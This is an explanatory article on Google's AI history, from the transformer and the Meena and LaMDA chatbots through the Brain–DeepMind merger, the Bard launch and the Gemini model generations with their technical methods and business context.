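For each word, the network produces three lists of numbers by multiplying the word's own list by weights learned in training. The query represents the kind of information that would help with this word, the key represents the kind of information the word can offer to others, and the value is the information itself. The formula is:

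Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values for all the words, and d is how many numbers each key contains. QKᵀ scores every query against every key by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. A higher score means a closer match. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the network is working on "barked" in the sentence "the dog barked". All the numbers in this example are made up. The query for "barked" is (2, 0, 1, 0). Each key has four numbers, so √d is 2.

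| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| dog | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| barked | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |

The score for "dog" is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. For the weights, softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each divided score, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by their total of 11.11. The output is the weighted average of the values:

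0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) ≈ (6.7, 2.5)

The new list for "barked" therefore consists mostly of information from "dog", which identifies what barked. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. Otherwise, softmax would often give one word nearly all the weight, and training would hardly change the network.

The full design runs this calculation eight times in parallel with different learned weights, so one copy can track grammar, for example, while another tracks meaning. It also adds a signal for each word's position, since attention alone would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same. When the network generates text, it gives later words a weight of zero so that they cannot affect its predictions.

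Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation using BLEU, which scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human ones. The transformer scored 28.4 from English into German, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier result. It scored 41.8 from English into French after three and a half days of training on eight chips. The single-network version of Google's recurrent system had scored 39.9 and needed about six times as much arithmetic to train.

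The researchers had shown that the transformer translated better than earlier models and took less computation to train, and that it could also analyse English grammar. They had not built a chatbot, which would take much larger transformers trained on much more text. Google published the design, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model in 2018.

Google did use transformers in its products. In October 2019 it began using one called BERT to interpret search queries. A mistake by BERT might put a link in the wrong place in the search results, but a chatbot's mistake would appear as a statement from Google.

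### Meena

Google's chatbot began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube. The public first heard of it in January 2020, under the name Meena. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described it as a transformer with 2.6 billion parameters, trained for 30 days on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

They also invented a test for it. People chatted with Meena about anything they liked, and crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The test included specificity because vague replies often make sense. On a fixed set of conversations, a program that always answered "I don't know" or "ok" got 70% for making sense but 0% for being specific. The final score was the average of the two percentages. Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people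 talking to each other and 56% for the best of four other chatbots.

The team that built Meena also designed the test, and in most cases each chatbot had only about 100 conversations. The instructions told the judges to mark down factually wrong replies, but only by using common sense, and the test had no separate score for accuracy. In one published conversation, Meena joked that a cow had gone to Harvard to study "bovine sciences". Inventing things like this is charming in a chat but would be a fault in a search engine.

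Adiwardana and colleagues also found that people gave higher scores to versions of Meena that predicted the next word better. The link was very strong, which suggested that Google could improve the chatbot simply by making it larger and training it on more text.

### LaMDA

Noam Shazeer, who had worked on the transformer, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Google announced it in May 2021. The following January, the paper *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described the largest version, which had 137 billion parameters. Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words for nearly 58 days, using 1,024 TPUs. It was about 50 times larger than Meena and was trained on nearly 40 times as much text.

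LaMDA did several jobs to produce each reply.

1. It wrote a number of possible replies to the conversation so far.
2. It predicted how people would rate each one for safety and discarded those below a threshold.
3. It ranked the rest by predicted quality, counting whether a reply made sense three times as heavily as whether it was specific or interesting.
4. It checked the factual claims in its draft by sending queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and rewrote the reply to fit the results.

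In one example, LaMDA's draft reply contained the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although his career was nearly over when she held her first solo exhibition. The search results did not support the claim, so LaMDA replaced it with a mention of her background in Japanese flower arrangement.

Making the model larger improved its conversation but did little for its safety, which improved mainly through training on people's ratings. Even after that training, LaMDA was far behind the crowd workers. Known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world. Unsupported replies were not always false, but this was a high failure rate for a company whose main product answers questions.

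### Who asked for a release

De Freitas and Shazeer thought chatbots would transform how people searched the internet. According to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business, they asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, build it into Google Assistant and, later, offer a public demonstration. Managers refused each time, although the Assistant team did experiment with LaMDA.

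Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on Meena, said that the leadership rejected even a limited release of the chatbot because it did not meet Google's AI Principles on safety and fairness. Google gave a similar reason in public. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) said that Google was not releasing a demonstration because of difficulties with safety and bias. MIT Technology Review thought this was probably wise and recalled Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist abuse within hours of its launch in 2016.

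When Google announced LaMDA in May 2021, it promised to use the technology in Assistant, Search and Workspace, its office software (9to5Google, 2023). Pichai presented two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. Later that year he personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, but he would not promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, a company whose chatbots play famous people and invented characters.

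### Blake Lemoine

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA, came to believe it was sentient. He published conversations with it in June 2022, and Google fired him the following month. Google said his claims had no merit and that he had broken its rules on employment and data security.

The conversations were weak evidence of sentience. A network that learns to continue human writing will write about fear and loneliness because people do, so its statements about feelings cannot show whether it has any. Fortune (2023) called LaMDA's claim to human-like consciousness false. But the conversations had convinced Lemoine, a Google engineer, which gave managers another reason to worry about how the public would react to a fluent chatbot.

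Lemoine said that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022 but dropped the idea after his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. He was in a good position to know about the controversy, but he also had a motive to see himself as the cause. That August, Google let small groups of the public use LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which limited it to a few set activities, such as talking about dogs. ChatGPT came out three months later and let people ask whatever they liked.

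### Why managers refused

Google had real safety concerns, which its own test results supported. Tay had shown what could go wrong, and Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru over the risks of language models in December 2020 had made the subject more sensitive. But these concerns better explain why Google refused an open launch than why it refused access for selected researchers. In 2019, OpenAI had already given researchers a version of GPT-2 while holding back the full model.

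Google also had more to lose than a startup if its chatbot made mistakes. A spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product, and that Google had to be more careful than smaller companies. This was partly an excuse for being late, but it was also partly true. Meta released a language model for scientists called Galactica in November 2022 and took down its public demonstration after three days because it wrote convincing nonsense. ChatGPT, released two weeks later, made similar mistakes but became enormously popular. OpenAI had presented it as an experiment, and few people had relied on the company for facts before.

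The innovator's dilemma is a more ambitious explanation. Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, used the term in 1997 for a problem that well-run companies can face. A new product is less profitable than the existing one and worse by the standards of the company's best customers, so managers sensibly put their effort elsewhere. A newcomer with no old business to protect then improves the new product until it takes the market.

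A chatbot fitted this description quite well, because it was less accurate than a search engine and had no obvious place for advertisements. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* reported that executives feared for both Google's reputation and its search advertising business, worth more than $200 billion. But the Wall Street Journal's sources described the harm that embarrassing public demonstrations might do to that business, and did not say that managers feared people would use LaMDA instead of Google's search engine.

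The dilemma also does not explain well why managers refused these requests. Meena was a companion for casual conversation and would have taken few searches away from Google. Assistant had more than 500 million monthly users, but they mostly used it to check the weather and make appointments, so improving it would not have threatened much advertising either. Google had also spent heavily on the new technology, whereas companies caught in the dilemma often neglect new technology. The threat to search probably made managers less willing to take a risk, but it was not the main reason they refused.

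Google's leaders also probably did not know how many people wanted a chatbot. Even OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to be so popular. De Freitas and Shazeer saw the demand earlier than most, but their managers heard many confident predictions from researchers and had little way to tell which would come true.

### What an AI answer would have cost

Using a chatbot for search would have been expensive, and estimates from early 2023 give an idea of the cost. They are now history, because computing costs per answer have since fallen a great deal. Analysts at Morgan Stanley estimated that Google had handled 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 at about a fifth of a cent each. They thought that adding 50-word AI answers to half of the searches would cost it about $6 billion a year. Google's search business had revenue of about $162 billion in 2022, which gives these averages:

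- revenue per search: $162 billion ÷ 3.3 trillion = 4.9 cents
- extra cost per AI answer: $6 billion ÷ 1.65 trillion = 0.36 cents
- revenue lost per AI answer, if people clicked on 10% fewer ads: 4.9 cents × 10% = 0.49 cents

The 10% fall in ad revenue is an assumption, since nobody knew how people would behave. On these figures, a fall of more than about 7% on the affected searches would have cost Google more than the computing. With a 10% fall, AI answers on half of all searches would have cost about $6 billion in computing and $8 billion in lost advertising. Google could have afforded this, though the total is nearly a fifth of Alphabet's 2022 operating profit of $75 billion.

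John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, gave a higher figure, telling Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. He expected the cost to fall quickly. At a fifth of a cent per ordinary search, an AI answer would have cost 2 cents, or 1.8 cents more. AI answers on half of all searches would therefore have added about $30 billion a year in computing costs, which would have made a full launch in search hard to justify to investors.

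Cost was a good argument against putting a chatbot into every search in 2021. But neither estimate explains why Google refused the small public demonstration that De Freitas and Shazeer had asked for, since the company could have limited the number of users.

### The code red and Bard

Google declared a "code red" in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) attributed this to fear for the search business. The New York Times reported at the time that Pichai had moved teams onto AI products and that Page and Brin had returned to advise on them.

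On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard, one day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power, which lowered the cost of each answer.

In a sample question in Google's advertisement for Bard, a parent asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. Bard wrongly answered, among other things, that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken the first such picture with the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile in 2004, 17 years before the Webb telescope's launch.

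Reuters reported the error on 8 February, the day Google presented its AI search plans in Paris. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. Investors were also disappointed by the Paris event and worried about Microsoft, so the error was probably not the only cause. Microsoft's preview of Bing had contained factual mistakes too, but Microsoft's shares did not fall comparably. Google's managers had been right that a chatbot's mistakes would hurt their company more than they would hurt a challenger.

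Google said that it often reviewed its conditions for releasing products and that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect. It also said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, which may have justified some of the change. But public excitement has no bearing on whether a chatbot is safe. Google applied its safety standards less strictly once it had a serious rival. In March 2023 it opened Bard to the public in Britain and the United States, with a waiting list.

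### What AI answers did to search revenue

Google began putting AI-written summaries above many of its search results in May 2024, which provides some evidence on whether such answers hurt advertising. Search revenue was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Four quarters at that level would total about $253 billion, over 50% more than in 2022.

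Using Alphabet's filing, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the 12% growth to people clicking on 8% more ads and advertisers paying 4% more per click. Pichai said that AI was bringing in more searches and that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in the past five years (Search Engine Roundtable, *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*, 2026). He gave no growth rate, so it is impossible to tell whether people now click on fewer ads per search.

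Google's advertising business has survived AI answers so far. Without them, it might have grown faster or, more plausibly, lost users to ChatGPT. It also shows signs of strain. Growth in clicks slowed to 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, and search revenue was about $1.6 billion below analysts' forecasts.

AI answers may also be hurting other websites. Google's executives worried in 2023 that these answers would take visitors away from publishers, whose pages supply much of the information. In the third quarter of 2026 Google showed 14% fewer ads on its partners' sites. Fewer visitors could explain this, though Google may also have changed how it places ads.

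The fear of losing search may have hurt Google more in programming. A Google DeepMind engineer told Nolan that in 2025 the company was so busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat that it neglected programming, where its rivals pulled ahead.

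## What changed when Google Brain and DeepMind were merged?

While Google was hurrying to release Bard, it was paying for two laboratories that were both trying to build the world's most capable AI. It merged them on 20 April 2023, mainly to concentrate its chips and researchers on one family of models, which became Gemini. Hassabis gained a much larger laboratory and a direct role in Google's products. But Gemini soon became so important to Google that senior managers took a closer interest in how the laboratory ran, and in August 2026 Hassabis handed over to a deputy based in California.

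### Two laboratories doing the same work

DeepMind and Google Brain were rivals inside one company. They worked thousands of miles apart and had different specialities, as Gizmodo's *Call Me 'DeepBrain'* noted, and DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more independence from Google. The separation did little harm while DeepMind worked on games and proteins and Google Brain on speech and translation, but then both took up language models. Google's researchers in California built LaMDA and PaLM, while DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla. An Analytics India Magazine article on Google's trouble catching up with OpenAI listed all four. DeepMind also had a chatbot, Sparrow, which it never released to the public.

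The two laboratories also used different code to train language models. Both used JAX, Google's software for running calculations on many chips at once, but each had written its own programs on top of it, so engineers could not simply move a training run from one laboratory to the other.

DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, published within a week of each other in spring 2022, give an idea of what this cost. The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × its parameters × the number of tokens, or fragments of text, it reads.

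| Model | Laboratory | Parameters | Tokens | Arithmetic (trillion trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.6 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, although it was a quarter of the size and took about as much arithmetic to train. DeepMind concluded that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, and that they should use about 20 tokens for each parameter. PaLM had fewer than 1.5. By DeepMind's rule, Google should have spent the same arithmetic on a model of about 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens:

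6 × 145 billion × 2.9 trillion ≈ 2.5 trillion trillion

PaLM still beat Chinchilla on many tests because it was trained with four times as much computing power, and nobody knows how much better a smaller model trained with the same computing power as PaLM would have been. The two groups could have avoided the problem without a merger by sharing results earlier, but that would not have given either group the other's chips.

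Hassabis has cited a shortage of computing power as a main reason for the merger. He said that "even someone like Google didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Google had plenty of chips by most standards. In 2023 Sifted cited an estimate that it would have five times OpenAI's computing power by the end of the year. But Google also needed chips for its products and cloud customers, and it was dividing the rest between two laboratories while OpenAI concentrated on one family of models.

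### The terms of the merger

Pichai and Hassabis announced the new structure in separate notes to staff, after several months of closer coordination between the laboratories.

| Person | Before | From 20 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of DeepMind | Chief executive of Google DeepMind |
| Jeff Dean | Head of Google Research | Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai |
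| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Head of research at DeepMind | Head of research and of a new Scientific Board |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Head of Google Brain | Member of the research leadership, under Kavukcuoglu |
| Eli Collins | Product manager in Google Research | Vice president of product at Google DeepMind |
| James Manyika | Head of technology and society at Google | Also head of Google Research |

DeepMind's leaders gained from the merger. Hassabis ran the combined laboratory, and the head of Google Brain now worked for DeepMind's head of research. The Scientific Board, with members from both laboratories, was to oversee the direction of research. Google Research kept its work on algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health and climate and, for the time being, its responsible AI teams.

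Pichai described Dean's new job as "elevated". According to two people cited in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023), he was moving out of management. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a chief scientist can have great influence without running a department. Pichai also put Dean in charge of the most important technical projects, beginning with "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models" (Gemini), which handle images and sound as well as text. Hassabis led the laboratory, but one of the leaders of its main project reported directly to Pichai.

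### How the merged laboratory worked

Dean of Google Brain and Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind jointly led the technical work on Gemini. Dean chose the name, which is Latin for "twins". The researchers trained the first Gemini models with JAX and Pathways, a Google system that lets a single program control thousands of chips across several data centres. The two groups no longer had to maintain rival sets of models.

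The merger pooled the two laboratories' chips, but competition for them continued inside Google DeepMind, where project leaders had to settle it among themselves. Calcalist's *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini* carried a Reuters report in August 2026 in which two people said that limited computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left some areas, including programming, short of resources. Four people blamed Google's bureaucracy for slow releases.

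Some researchers worried from the start about the future of research with no immediate use, and former employees told Sifted in 2023 that it was unclear what the merger meant for foundational research. Some of this work survived for years because teams under Dean, Vinyals and other prominent leaders had unusual freedom to pursue projects unrelated to training Gemini, three people told Reuters.

By 2026 staff were complaining of exhaustion and distant leadership. One engineer told Nolan that they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time and that Hassabis never seemed to walk around the Gemini offices. A Google spokesperson replied that Hassabis was frequently in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. Unhappy people are more likely to talk to reporters, so these complaints may not be typical. But Reuters also heard that Hassabis had stepped back from managing Gemini soon after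 its 2023 launch and left it to his deputies.

Sergey Brin became more visible as Hassabis stepped back. Brin began coming to the office three or four days a week in 2023, and in February 2025 he told employees in a memo that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" of productivity. He has no executive post but holds a large share of Alphabet's votes. One person told Reuters that Brin backed Kavukcuoglu. At a town hall in April 2026, Brin urged hundreds of staff to move faster.

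The merger probably helped Google catch up. Gemini 3 briefly led its rivals in November 2025, and Hassabis told Fortune that the laboratory had "really got into our groove". Alphabet's shares rose by about 65% in 2025, but this is poor evidence about the merger because the search and cloud businesses also affect the price. Nobody can know how two separate laboratories would have done if they had cooperated more closely.

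### Teams moving in and out

For the first two years after the merger, Google kept adding teams to the laboratory. It began moving some out in 2026.

| Date | Team | Move |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Google Research teams that built models | Into Google DeepMind |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Into Google DeepMind |
| October 2024 | Gemini app | Into Google DeepMind |
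| January 2025 | AI Studio and the Gemini API, which developers use to build on Gemini | Into Google DeepMind |
| Announced 6 August 2026 | Several nontechnical teams | To Google's corporate structure |
| Early September 2026 | AI responsibility team, about 90 people | To Google's global affairs division |

Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the 2024 transfers were meant to put the model building that used the most computing power in one place, and to bring responsible AI researchers closer to where the models were made. He moved other responsibility teams to Google's Trust and Safety department, which was investing more in testing.

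Taking over the Gemini app was a bigger change for the laboratory. Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, argued that moving the app's team to Google DeepMind would improve feedback, get new models into the app faster, and help with post-training, the further training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. This made sense, because the people who train a chatbot learn a lot from how its users behave. But Google DeepMind now had to run a consumer product and compete for users. By August 2026 the app had more than 950 million monthly users.

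The responsibility team's move to global affairs has caused the most concern. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, citing The Wall Street Journal. Some members feared they would lose access to the work of Gemini's developers. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that staff worried about the team's independence because global affairs also handles lobbying and public policy.

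A team that tests models can benefit from working outside the department that builds them, because its managers do not have to meet the release date. But a division responsible for Google's reputation has its own reasons to dislike bad results, and testers who see a model late can do little to change it. The move left some safety work in the laboratory. In September 2026, Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* still described Legg as the leader of the laboratory's technical AGI safety teams.

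### The change of leadership in August 2026

When Hassabis became chair and Alphabet's chief scientist on 5 August 2026, Google abolished the lab's post of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president under Pichai, and a Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say over major decisions. In their notes to staff, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as Hassabis's choice. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on shaping the future of AGI, and Hassabis wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture".

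Dean and Vinyals left the same day to start a company with two other senior Google researchers, so Gemini lost both of its original technical leaders. Google said the two announcements were not connected, Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Alphabet invested in the new company. Dean, who had spent 27 years at Google, told The New York Times that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

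Many employees learned of the changes only when Google made them public. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, described the changes as a transfer of leadership from London and said people disagreed about why Hassabis had stepped back. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the loss of the chief executive's post meant Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

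Google denied that power was shifting to Mountain View. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the laboratory would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. At a staff meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that daily work would stay largely the same.

That assurance was plausible, because much of the power had already moved. Pichai had made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in 2025 to put Gemini into all its products, and Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to Mountain View. Five people told Reuters that he had been in charge of model development for more than a year before August 2026. But the same facts weaken Google's denial that power was shifting, because the person with the final say now works at headquarters and has a second job serving Google's products.

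Kavukcuoglu gave an interview to the Financial Times at the end of November, after Google had released four Gemini 4 models. Mathur quoted him as saying, "Being at the frontier is priority zero and Google is executing." He attributed the recent progress partly to AI models that help develop their successors, but said that people would continue to oversee the process. Mint (2026) reported that he thought Brin's involvement had given the work more focus.

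### How much independence was left?

A laboratory inside a company is more independent if it has its own chief executive, controls its own computing budget, decides what to publish and has few products to run. By these criteria, the laboratory lost some of its independence at each stage.

| Criterion | 2014 to April 2023 | April 2023 to October 2024 | October 2024 to August 2026 | Since August 2026 |
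|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Hassabis | Hassabis | Hassabis, though Kavukcuoglu came to run Gemini | None |
| Computing budget | Depended on Alphabet, but separate from Google Brain's | Combined with Google Brain's | Tension with Google Cloud over chips | Google Cloud expects less tension |
| Publication | Mostly its own decision | Mostly its own decision | Stricter limits, to protect Gemini | Google promises "research autonomy" |
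| Products | Few | Models for Google's products | Also the Gemini app and developer tools | The same, under Google's chief AI architect |

DeepMind's strongest claim to independence was that it had almost no products, until it took over the Gemini app in October 2024. Taking on the app probably changed the laboratory more than the loss of a title did two years later, because a laboratory running a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has to care about release dates and rival products.

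Running Gemini also gave the laboratory more influence, since Google could hardly ignore the people who made its most important technology. According to an earlier Reuters investigation, Hassabis had used his position to resist some plans that might have earned Alphabet more money, although his allies denied that he had neglected the business. Dismissing a Nobel laureate who had founded the laboratory would also have hurt Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu knows the laboratory's research as well as almost anyone, but his lower public standing gives him less influence in a dispute with Pichai.

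The research least connected to Gemini is the most vulnerable. By mid-August 2026, Google had not said what would happen to the teams whose leaders had left, and some staff feared losing their remaining protection from commercial demands.

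## How has Gemini developed, and how does it compare with its rivals?

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, eight months after it merged its two laboratories. Gemini briefly led the field in November 2025, then fell well behind OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026, when Google repeatedly missed release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Four Gemini 4 models closed most of the gap that autumn. By late November 2026, Google's best model ranked third on a leading independent index, behind one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic.

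### The generations

Google sells most generations of Gemini in several sizes. Pro models are large, while Flash models are smaller, faster and cheaper. The Gemini 4 models are named after chemical elements instead.

| Date | Model | Main change | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | One network trained on text, images, sound and video | Google claimed a narrow lead over OpenAI's GPT-4 |
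| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Could take in a million tokens at once | Far ahead of rivals on length of input |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Could produce images and speech and use tools | Better than 1.5 Pro in Google's tests, and faster |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoned before answering | First on LMArena, where users vote between anonymous answers |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Better reasoning and coding; in Google Search from the first day | Briefly first overall |
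| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Better reasoning | Among the leaders |
| 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | More efficient than 3.5 Flash | Behind models from at least five other developers |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Answers of up to a million tokens | Google claimed records in coding tests |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Engineering tasks that last for days | First on the Artificial Analysis index, with 59 |
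| Autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Speed and low price | The cheapest Gemini 4 model |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Close to Carbon's ability at a lower standard price | Third on the Artificial Analysis index, with 61 |

A developer's claims about its own model depend heavily on how it runs the tests. Google's announcement of Gemini 1.0 emphasized MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Gemini Ultra, the largest version, beat GPT-4 when each model worked through every question 32 times and gave the most common answer if there was a clear one. GPT-4 was ahead under the usual method, in which each model saw five sample questions and answered once. Google's technical report included both results.

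### One network for text, images and sound

Earlier systems often combined separate programs. For example, a speech recogniser would turn sound into text for a language model to process, losing the speaker's tone. Google instead trained Gemini on several kinds of data together.

1. Software converts everything into tokens. A piece of text becomes word fragments, a picture becomes a few hundred lists of numbers, and a video becomes a series of still pictures, usually one per second, plus its sound.
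2. The tokens go into a single sequence in their original order, so a photograph can sit between two paragraphs.
3. The transformer's attention calculation works across the whole sequence. A word in a question can draw directly on the part of a picture that it refers to.
4. Training adjusts one set of weights for all of this material.

Gemini originally used 258 tokens for each video frame, so an hour of video, at one frame per second, took about 930,000 tokens. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to use 66 tokens per frame, so three hours took about 710,000 tokens, which left room in the context window for the sound. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) gives three hours as the limit.

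### Mixture-of-experts and the million-token window

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the weights. Gemini 1.5 Pro was a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain many parallel blocks of weights, called experts. A small network called the router picks a few experts for each token. If a layer has 16 experts and the router picks two, the layer can store what 16 blocks have learned but do the arithmetic of only two. The router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts, so developers add a penalty during training that spreads the work. Google Brain researchers, including Noam Shazeer and Jeff Dean, had published a version of this design in 2017. Google said that 1.5 Pro was about as good as 1.0 Ultra and took less computing power to train, but did not publish the number of experts or weights.

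Google also extended the context window, the amount of material a model can take into account at once, from about 32,000 tokens in Gemini 1.0 to a million, or about 700,000 words, in 1.5 Pro. Longer windows are difficult because attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A window 31 times as long needs nearly 1,000 times as many comparisons if the model makes all of them. Google credited the increase to improvements in the model's design, data and software but did not explain them in detail.

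Google tested whether the model could use all this material by hiding one sentence, the "needle", in a long text made of essays, the "haystack". The sentence gave a "magic number" for a particular city, and the researchers asked for the number while varying the sentence's position and the length of the text. Gemini 1.5 Pro found it more than 99% of the time, even in an experimental version with ten million tokens. But a sentence about magic numbers stands out from essays, and the model had only one fact to find. When the researchers hid 100 needles and asked for all of them, it found about 70% in texts of up to 128,000 tokens and just over 60% in texts of a million.

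A more demanding experiment used Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and some sample sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, which is not a high standard for a translator. To do this, it must have combined information from many pages.

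The input window has hardly grown since. Google offered two million tokens on 1.5 Pro in 2024, but Neon takes one million. Output has grown more recently. Argon can write a million tokens in one response, up from 64,000, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). A response that long would cost $10 at Argon's introductory price.

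### Reasoning before answering

A language model normally begins its answer at once and cannot go back to correct the first words. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Google released an experimental model that did the same in December and made the method standard in Gemini 2.5.

Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning. They give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or software that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, writing out its reasoning each time, and training rewards the successful ones, which makes similar reasoning more likely. The model learns to try a second approach or check a step because this tends to produce right answers.

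Reasoning costs money because customers pay for the tokens the model writes while working. Neon therefore offers four levels of effort, from low to "xhigh". In Artificial Analysis' own tests, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon at high effort matched Carbon's score of 60 for less than half of Carbon's standard cost of $7.76 per task. At xhigh it scored one point more and cost $6.44. On a test of visual reasoning called GDP.pdf, it did worse at xhigh (28.0%) than at high (33.4%). The programmer Copes also advised in a review, *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* (2026), that xhigh rarely justifies its price.

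### Small models from large ones

Google has made some of its smaller models by distillation, which means training a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". It distilled Gemini Nano, which runs on phones, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose teacher was 1.5 Pro.

Ordinary training tells a model only which word came next in a text. A teacher gives a probability for every possible word, which contains more information. Suppose the text is "the cat slept on the", and the teacher gives "mat" 0.6, "sofa" 0.3 and "moon" 0.1. The student's error is:

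error = −Σ (teacher's probability × natural logarithm of student's probability)

If the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly, the error is 0.90, the lowest possible. If the student gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, ranking "moon" first, the error is 1.50, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the error. From this one example the student learns that "sofa" is also a good answer and "moon" is a poor one.

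Flash models suit Google because it has to serve a very large number of people cheaply. Google released several in the summer of 2026, while its new large model was late.

### The missing Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that it was the first Gemini model to go into Search on its launch day. The Gemini app then had more than 650 million monthly users. Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that for a brief moment Google had the smartest model in the world.

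Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro at its I/O conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and Nolan counted three missed deadlines by August. On 21 July Google instead released three smaller models, including one for cybersecurity, and said Gemini 4 was coming, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026). Hill-Smith said in August that the strongest Gemini model on sale was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. In October the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026) that Google had shelved 3.5 Pro.

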